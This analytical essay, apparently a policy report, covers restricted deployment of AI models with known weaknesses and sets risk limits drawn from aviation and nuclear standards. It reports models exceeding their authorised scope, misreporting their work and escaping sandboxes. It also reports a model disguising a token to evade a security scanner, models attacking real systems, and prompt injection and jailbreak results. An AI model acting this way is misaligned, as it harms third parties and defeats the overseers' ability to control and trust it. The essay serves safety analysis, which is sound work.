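The airline can order a new light, but the developer may not know how to remove the weakness. A ten-day repair deadline would then usefully force the developer to decide whether to continue, but it wouldn't produce a fix. Unlike a broken light, which can't get round the rule against flying at night, an agent rewarded for finishing its task may find a way round the rule against using the network.

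### Conditions that rule restriction out

American rules keep some equipment off the list altogether, including certified equipment "essential for safe operations under all operating conditions", according to the copy of the regulation at LegalFix. Similarly, any of the following four conditions should rule out restricted deployment, unless the restrictions make serious harm impossible whatever the model does. An agent that can read public web pages but can't send, buy or delete anything might qualify for that exception, but few agents that companies want to sell would.

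The most obvious case is harm that is both fast and irreversible. If monitoring takes time *d* to raise an alarm, and staff take a further time *r* to stop the model, they can prevent only harm that takes longer than

*d* + *r*.

When an OpenAI model got round its network isolation on 20 September 2026, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A response that slow couldn't stop a file from leaking. Restriction can still work when fast damage is reversible, such as a deleted file that staff can restore from a backup, or when irreversible damage builds up slowly enough for somebody to interrupt it.

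Restricting a system's tasks also works only if someone can describe what triggers the weakness. A firm can keep a van with fading brakes on flat roads because it knows that long descents cause the problem. If the brakes failed occasionally and no mechanic could find the cause, no choice of route would help. Similarly, if a model occasionally deletes files during ordinary work for no identifiable reason, its developer can't list the tasks to forbid and can only remove its ability to delete files.

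Some weaknesses disable the means of detecting them. If an agent misreports its work, the user approves the next step on false information, and any failure count based on the agent's reports is too low. Network logs and other records kept outside the model still work, so the developer must check whether they would reveal the harm on their own. Many developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model scored better on alignment tests than an earlier one, but its chain of thought became harder to monitor. The better score deserves less confidence because one way of checking it has become weaker.

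Finally, a restriction can't depend on the good conduct that the weakness has put in doubt. If an agent is known to exceed its scope, telling it to stay within scope is no safeguard. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by Britain's AISI, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets even after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. In some cases it reasoned that an action was outside the limits but went ahead because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The results still show why written limits need technical enforcement, such as a sandbox that blocks connections to out-of-scope targets.

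### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the release because the model didn't meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Most of the company's public comment on the decision comes from its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reports its work to the user.

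The Journal's report, which other outlets have relayed, described the model as more deceptive than its predecessor because in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the report also said the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and turned to outside tools when using them could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that Jain told the Journal the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the report didn't name. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, the network incident of 20 September involved a different model.

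The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before the work is complete. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. When an agent is denied access and looks for another way in, whether it is being persistent or exceeding its scope depends on whether the user would have approved.

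OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra instead of restricting it. Restriction was an option, since OpenAI had limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities only weeks before. But that restriction addressed misuse by people, which a company can reduce by choosing its users. The reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra came from the model's own conduct during ordinary work, and choosing trustworthy users does not prevent those.

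The reported weaknesses also meet two of the conditions that rule restriction out. An agent that misreports its work undermines the user's checks, and instructions can't restrict an agent that exceeds its authorisation. OpenAI could have confined GPT-6.1 Astra to a tight sandbox, but that would have removed much of the reason to use a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. This is an inference from the published facts, and commercial considerations may have mattered too. Customers missed an upgrade but could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

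The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from independent researchers. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the halt a small step and argued for enforceable government rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

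Baronchelli's comparison is persuasive for a weakness with no known trigger, but not for every known weakness, as the example of the van with fading brakes shows. He also warned that tests of a single agent can't always predict how a group of agents will behave, so a failure to respect limits could spread through their interactions. He noted that the information released doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without failure rates, or even the names of the two evaluations, an outsider can't fill in the most important entries of the weakness record. OpenAI's decision looks right based on what is known, but the public has to rely on the company for the facts behind it.

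### How the record goes wrong

A developer can mistake one set of test results for a full description of a weakness. OpenAI reported that in its own evaluations GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

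Both findings may be correct. The tests set different tasks, and AISI's figures count completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to break the rules. But a developer with only one set of results would have recorded a clear improvement or a clear deterioration, and either would have been misleading. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Every rate in a weakness record needs the same caution, along with the name of the test, its tasks, and the safeguards that were switched on.

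The other common error is to train away a symptom and record the weakness as fixed. Suppose an agent claims to have run software checks that it never ran, and the developer trains it on examples of this until the false claims disappear from the test. The agent may have become more honest about its work in general, or it may have learned to be accurate only about software checks and still invent the results of a literature search. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it uses the same kind of example as the training. Barez made this point about GPT-6.1 Astra when he asked for evidence that any improvement "holds beyond those tests".

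A better check uses tasks that the developer wrote after the training and that differ from the training examples. OpenAI's amended card for GPT-6 Astra identifies which alignment evaluations the company built this way. Until the developer has confirmed the improvement on such tasks, it should describe the weakness only as "less frequent in these tests" and keep the restrictions.

The developer should also repeat the tests for the system's other known weaknesses, because fixing one can worsen another. Training an agent to give up less easily may make it more likely to exceed its scope, and training it to ask permission more often may make it give up too easily again.

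OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's summary of its safety tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI hasn't said whether the omissions have the same cause as the misreporting in GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does at least list them separately, as "blocker deception", when a single alignment score would have hidden them.

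## Choosing the restrictions

If nothing in the weakness record rules out using restrictions, the developer has to decide which ones to use. A useful restriction makes the weakness appear less often, makes its effects less serious, or helps someone notice it sooner.

A rough calculation helps with the choice. If an agent does *v* tasks a day, each with probability *p* of causing harm, and nobody notices the problem for *t* days, the expected number of harms before anyone reacts is

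*v* × *p* × *t*.

Suppose an email agent handles 1,000 messages a day and leaks a file once in every 10,000 messages. If nobody notices for 30 days, the expected number of leaks in that time is three. If the developer caps the agent at 100 messages a day and checks its outgoing mail every week, the expected number of leaks between checks is 0.07, although the model is no safer. This calculation leaves out how bad each leak is, which depends mostly on the agent's tools and data.

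### What each restriction does

| Restriction | Effect on the weakness | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Fewer people try to misuse the model. No effect on attacks from outsiders or on the model's own errors. | Legitimate users outside the group get nothing |
| Permitted tasks | Appears less often if particular tasks trigger it, and does less damage if the risky tasks are off limits | The model can't help with harmless work of the same kind |
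| Tools and credentials | Does less damage, since an agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone | The user has to do those steps |
| Network access | Appears less often because less hostile text gets in, and does less damage because files can't get out | No web research or software downloads |
| Data | Does less damage, since the agent can't leak what it never sees | Answers lack context |
| Human approval | Does less damage, and somebody notices sooner, if the person understands the request | Time and attention |
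| Volume | Fewer harms in total, at the same rate per task | Slow or unavailable at busy times |
| Duration | Fewer harms in total, and a fixed date for review | Customers can't plan around the model |

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) already lists identity checks, rate limits and content filters as baseline practice for hosted models.

Limits on volume and duration are crude, but they work even if the developer has misunderstood the weakness. A rule against opening PDF attachments fails if calendar invitations also trigger the problem, but a cap of 100 messages a day still limits how often the problem can occur.

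Limits on tools and credentials often give the most protection for the least inconvenience. An agent that sorts email has to read and label messages but doesn't have to send any. A login that permits only reading and labelling stops the agent from sending messages, whatever the model does.

Human approval is easy to overrate. Whenever GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in AISI's simulated tests, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model often asked before attacking and sometimes took this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Approval should mean that a person has agreed to one specific action, and software outside the model should block that action until the person agrees.

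### A browser agent with a thousand users

Anthropic combined several of these restrictions when it first released a browser agent in August 2025. The agent is a Chrome extension that can click, type and fill in forms for a user, and its known weakness was prompt injection. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one test without the safeguards, the agent followed instructions in an email that appeared to come from the user's employer and deleted messages for "mailbox hygiene" without checking with the user.

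Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers and looked for people whose work was not safety-critical or sensitive. It blocked the agent from financial, adult and piracy sites, and made it ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. These limits reduced the harm an attack could do, but did not make the model harder to fool. Blocking financial sites kept a fooled agent away from bank accounts, the confirmations gave the user a chance to intervene, and the cap on users limited how many people could be hurt. If every user had met one attack like those in the test, with the agent working unattended, about 112 attacks would have succeeded, compared with about 112,000 if there had been a million users.

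The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without complete protection was a good idea. He was right about unattended use, but Anthropic ran all its safety tests in a mode it did not recommend to users, in which the agent acts without asking. The default mode was presumably safer, but the published figures don't show by how much.

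A small pilot also attracts few attackers, because criminals have little reason to design an attack for 1,000 people. Anthropic could learn from the pilot how people use the agent, but a lack of incidents would have been weak evidence of what would happen at a larger scale.

In 2026 Anthropic opened the agent to every paid plan. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the original evaluation still succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so the company built a harder evaluation using attacks from professional testers. The results below count only attacks that reached the model.

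| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |
| Fable 5 with current safeguards | 0.3% |

The current safeguards include probes, which scan web content for likely injections, and a classifier, a separate AI system that compares each action with what the user asked for. The older safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so most of the progress came from better training and the newer safeguards. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and judged them all low severity. These rates can't be compared directly with the 11.2% of 2025 because the attacks are now stronger. An Anthropic help page reports a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, from a different internal test.

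Anthropic also relaxed a restriction. By default, the classifier now approves actions that it judges safe, though users can go back to approving actions themselves. This may well be an improvement, since users can get bored and approve actions without checking them. But the agent uses the user's existing logins, so an attack that the classifier misses can reach any site that the agent is allowed to visit and where the user is signed in. The low rates also apply to attacks that Anthropic's testers already know, and the company calls prompt injection "a moving target".

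### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's main restriction on Claude Mythos Preview was on who could use it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the company feared that criminals would use it for attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, about 50 organisations according to Dataconomy (2026), so other defenders couldn't use the model either.

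OpenAI chose broader access for its cyber models. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes a scheme that gives users more powerful functions as they complete higher levels of identity verification. The scheme grew from a limited pilot in February 2026 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. A company can't vet thousands of people as closely as 50 organisations, but broader access lets many more defenders repair their systems. Which policy prevents more harm depends on how many attackers pass the checks, and neither company appears to have published that figure.

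In June Anthropic released a more capable model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the high-risk requests. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted organisations, is the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a biology programme that would lift the biology safeguards for its members but keep the cyber ones.

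This design restricts tasks for the public and makes exceptions for chosen users, which is much less wasteful than withholding the whole model. Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users far more than others. At launch, Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model. A biologist would therefore get the older model for most of a day's work, while a novelist might never notice the restriction.

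The safeguards held up well in early tests. An outside competition produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that staff can find attacks spread across many requests. Business customers lose some privacy as a result, though Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it.

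One restriction caused problems almost immediately. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI, and its documentation said that users would not see when this happened. Futurism reports that researchers objected fiercely, and that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. A hidden limit is harder for an attacker to map, but honest users cannot tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, which gives them reason to distrust the model's answers.

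### GPT-6 Astra and its trusted testers

OpenAI used a similar division when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers and developers were due to get access within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems but blocks requests to create exploits. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions at first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to enlarge that group.

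OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's training, so classifiers and account checks had to stop them. OpenAI also monitors the released model whenever it uses tools, and the monitor can halt a task that looks unauthorised. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who connect their own software to the model.

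AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers for the simulations described earlier. The model completed supply-chain attacks, created fake identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5, an older model, completed no supply-chain attacks.

Nobody had asked the model for these attacks, so trusted testers are exposed to them too. If OpenAI lifts the cyber filters for these testers, they may face more risk from the model's own conduct than ordinary customers do. Monitoring still covers them, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to try. A trusted group with fewer filters should therefore work in a tighter sandbox than the public.

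AISI's later results make the filters even more important. In December it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched the safeguards off, no human defenders took part, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended.

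OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. That is a fair objection to reading the result as a description of the public product. But the ability these safeguards restrict costs less than half as much to use as it did one model earlier, so attackers gain more by bypassing them.

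### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

Staff use is also a form of restricted deployment, and OpenAI had to suspend it for one model in 2026. The model, which OpenAI had trained to work on its own for very long periods, disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the events that led to the suspension.

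In one incident, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public benchmark and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results to a public GitHub page. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so it could publish there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method. As in prompt injection, the model followed an instruction in its reading material over its user's, but nobody had planted this one.

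In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that scored a task. A security scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then disguised the token so the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and stated this purpose in its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

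The monitor mainly shortens the time before somebody notices a problem, which matters a great deal for a model that works for days. The evidence that it works is limited, because the replay covered a small set of situations that OpenAI already knew about. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, so some of the improvement could be chance.

The label "low severity" also understates how serious some of the missed cases were. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model logged into other machines under its user's account for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. A developer should rate a missed action by the harm it could have done, because a similar action may succeed next time.

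### How restrictions fail

A restriction may never have been in place. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

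Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines, provided by an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. A source told Axios that the companies involved hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed a similar error, in which one of its models exploited a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

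The false instruction probably made matters worse, because a model told that it can't reach the internet has a reason to treat any system it finds as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising in its reasoning that the target was real. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised the same thing, though Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents.

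The earliest breach dated from April, and Anthropic found it only in late July, so *t* in the formula above was about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed either. It would have helped to add a simple check before every run, trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancelling the run if the attempt succeeded. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. It had left them off to measure what the models could do, so they weren't there as a backup when the network restriction failed.

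A restriction can be configured correctly and still be too loose. During an AISI test in July, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the classifiers to reproduce what a capable attacker could do.

Restrictions also weaken through a series of small changes. Suppose over a year a developer admits ten times as many users, each user gives the agent three times as many tasks, and the share of actions that run without approval doubles. Each change may look modest to the team responsible, but together they multiply the number of unapproved actions by 60. Anthropic's browser agent went from 1,000 users to every paying customer, and from human to automatic approval. Anthropic had good test results to justify this, but in 2025 it had promised only to get the attack rates "much closer to zero" before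 expanding. If it had specified a target rate, outsiders could have judged whether it waited long enough. At each expansion, the developer should compare total exposure with the original deployment, not just with the previous step.

Finally, people who can't use a restricted model may turn to something less safe. Hugging Face's investigators did this when closed models blocked their work. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Restricting a hosted model's cyber functions may therefore delay unrestricted access to similar abilities by less than a year. That delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, and users who get a decent answer from it have less reason to go elsewhere.

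### Why open weights can't be a restricted deployment

A developer can enforce restrictions only while it controls the computer that runs the model. On its own servers, it can check who is asking, count requests, keep records and switch the model off. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only ask them to follow its restrictions. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see whether anyone obeys it.

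*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, describes a tool for removing models' safeguards. The tool's maker told the Financial Times that users had created more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that people had downloaded these 13 million times. The download count doesn't show how many people did anything harmful. In the Financial Times' tests, some altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before release.

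Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may give longer-lasting protection than teaching a model to refuse, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to recover. AISI tested this filtering on open-weight protein models and found it effective, but the protection may not last if somebody trains the model further.

Publishing a model's weights is general release, so a developer deciding whether to publish them should assume that some users will have the model without any safeguards. A hospital that downloads the model and runs it on a closed network restricts only its own copy.

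### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

In November 2026 some people at AI companies and in the wider research community wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, the opposite of releasing open weights, and others wanted to stop training new ones. More than two dozen sources described the debate to Mills (2026) for *AI employees sound alarm*. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release.

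The case for restricting a model to internal use is strongest when the concern is misuse. Criminals without access to the model can't jailbreak it, and a company can supervise a few hundred employees more closely than millions of customers. The public could still get some of the benefit, because the company could sell products and scientific results made with the model without giving anyone outside access to it.

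Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company is a neutral judge, because both earn money from releasing models, but past incidents support Anthropic's point. OpenAI's long-horizon model escaped its sandbox when only staff could use it, and an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack.

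Internal use may increase the risk from a model's own actions, because staff are likely to give their best model access to source code, training systems and the company's other models, which no customer would get. The company still has to limit the model's tools, its network access and how long it can run, and someone outside the team that depends on the model should be able to switch it off.

Another objection is that restricting access concentrates power. Mint reported in June that the limits on Fable 5 had fed a debate over who should control dangerous capabilities, and Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect complained that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Internal-only use would concentrate power much more, since a few companies would have abilities that their competitors, independent researchers and most governments could not examine. For example, California's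 public report on a new model is due when the developer makes the model available to others, so a model used only internally may never have one.

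## Setting the highest acceptable probability of harm

Restrictions lower the risk of a deployment but rarely remove it, so somebody has to decide how much risk may remain. AI companies mostly state their limit in words such as "acceptable". Older industries also use numerical limits, each set for a specific unit, such as per year, per flight hour or per time a safety device is needed.

### Limits in other industries

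| Source of the limit | Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | A safety device fails when needed | 1 in 100 per demand |
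| FAA | A system failure that kills many people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk above its limits as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, British law requires employers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Ziosi and colleagues cite the same boundaries, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant per year, from the British nuclear regulator.

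An AI developer that adopted this duty would have to keep reducing risk even after meeting its limit. For example, it should add a confirmation step that takes the user a few seconds if doing so would halve the number of harmful actions.

HSE's figures limit the risk to each person but not the total number of deaths. A product that exposed ten million people to an annual risk of death of 1 in a million would kill about ten people a year on average. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that a risk from everyday AI that is minor for one user may become intolerable across a vast number of users.

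The American nuclear figure is a target for damage to the reactor core, which comes before any harm to people. Core damage may injure nobody if the containment building holds, but engineers can estimate its probability more confidently than they can estimate deaths in a nearby town. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a dangerous action that gets past every safeguard, whether or not it causes harm.

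IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, sets four *safety integrity levels*. At level 1, a device that is needed no more than once a year must fail less than 1 time in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For devices used more often, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. These figures apply to random hardware breakdowns. To control software errors, the standard prescribes development methods, because design errors don't occur at random the way worn parts break. A weakness in an AI model is more like a software error, so the model's failure rate in tests may not hold in new conditions.

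### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the aviation figure from their rules for Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts the reasoning. The regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

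(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The limits are looser for less severe failures. The FAA's guidance allows about 1 in 10 million per flight hour for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about 1 in 100,000 for one that causes physical distress and possibly injuries.

The FAA doesn't rely on these numbers alone. It also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Meeting the number also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The binding regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which it defines as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. The figure of one in a billion appears only in the guidance, as an aid to judgement.

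The FAA also considers it infeasible to put a probability on errors by pilots and maintenance staff. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the crew responds correctly. Otherwise the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. Assuming a correct response is reasonable for trained pilots, but an AI developer that counts human approval as a safeguard needs evidence of how often its own users catch a bad request.

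### The rule for hidden failures

The aviation rule most relevant to a known weakness deals with *latent failures*, which nobody notices when they occur. Suppose a backup valve sticks shut. The aircraft flies normally, but one more failure could destroy it. The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area* (2006) calls the risk under such conditions *specific risk*. A fleet-wide average can hide this risk because few aircraft have the stuck valve at any one time.

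For years, different parts of an aircraft had different rules on acceptable risk. EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* (2014) proposed standardising them, which led to a European rule in 2020. The American version, 14 CFR 25.1309(b)(5), took effect in September 2024. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the earlier regulations did not stop the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe.

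The new rule applies when two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show that:

- adding further protection is impractical;
- once any one hidden failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", which the guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less; and
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one later failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

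The limit of one in a billion still applies as well. The European counterpart, CS 25.1309(b)(5), differs mainly in wording.

An example in the FAA's guidance shows what the extra conditions add. A component fails without warning at a rate of 4 in a million per hour, and maintenance staff inspect it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed by the time of an inspection is about 4 in 1,000. A second failure is so rare that the probability of both is still one in a billion, but the design doesn't comply because 4 in 1,000 exceeds the limit for hidden failures. Inspecting the component every 250 hours would reduce the probability to 1 in 1,000, which would meet that limit.

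The FAA treats jammed flight controls similarly, excluding them from its ordinary calculation because working out the probability of a jam isn't practical. The manufacturer has to assume that the controls have jammed and show that any further failures that could prevent a safe landing have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. EASA sets the same limit. Engineers can therefore limit the danger from a jam without knowing how often jams happen.

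The 2024 rule also covers aircraft that take off with a known system failure affecting their structural strength. The aircraft must keep the required safety margins with that failure and after any further failure. The margins depend partly on how long the aircraft spends in the failed condition, so a short time can justify a smaller margin. If the further failure has a rate above 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, the FAA allows no reduction in the margin.

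### Why a known weakness needs a conditional limit

A *conditional* limit assumes that the failure has already happened. It suits a known weakness because an average can make the weakness look harmless. Suppose one of a developer's agents causes a serious harm once in every 20,000 tasks. The developer also sells a harmless translation tool that handles 99 times as many tasks. The average across both products is one serious harm in 2 million tasks, but the agent's customers still face one in every 20,000.

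A conditional limit caps how often the safeguards may fail to stop a dangerous action, assuming the model has already taken it. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the measured rate of the weakness, which an attacker or an unfamiliar task can change. Staff can test the safeguards by staging dangerous actions instead of waiting for the model to produce them.

But an AI developer shouldn't just copy the figure of 1 in 100,000. Aviation regulators accept that much remaining risk partly because the hidden failure is rare, whereas a known weakness is always present in every copy of the model. A better precedent is an exemption in a neighbouring paragraph of the FAA's regulation. A manufacturer doesn't have to eliminate a hidden failure or shorten its duration if the system meets the full safety standard on the assumption that the failure has occurred. The FAA explains that the failure's probability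 then "becomes 1" in the calculation. A developer can likewise require its safeguards to keep the probability of harm within the full limit while the weakness is present.

### The limit for the example agent

*The example agent* is an invented case, with invented numbers, that shows how to calculate such a limit. A developer wants to release an agent to a restricted group of customers for 90 days, during which it will carry out 40,000 tasks. Its known weakness is that it takes an out-of-scope action in 0.5% of tasks. If nothing stops the action, it causes serious harm 1% of the time, for example by permanently destroying a customer's records.

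The developer sets a *risk budget*, the total expected number of serious harms that it will allow over the whole deployment. The budget here is 0.01. The expected number of serious harms is

*N* × *w* × *m* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *w* is the rate of the weakness, *m* is the probability that all the safeguards miss an out-of-scope action, and *h* is the probability of serious harm once they have missed it.

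Without safeguards, *m* is 1, and the calculation gives

40,000 × 0.005 × 1 × 0.01 = 2.

The agent would take about 200 out-of-scope actions and cause about two serious harms. To stay within the budget, the safeguards have to reduce that figure from 2 to 0.01, so

*m* ≤ 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

At that limit, the safeguards would on average miss one of the 200 actions. If the harms occur independently, the probability of at least one serious harm during the 90 days is about 1%, compared with about 86% without safeguards.

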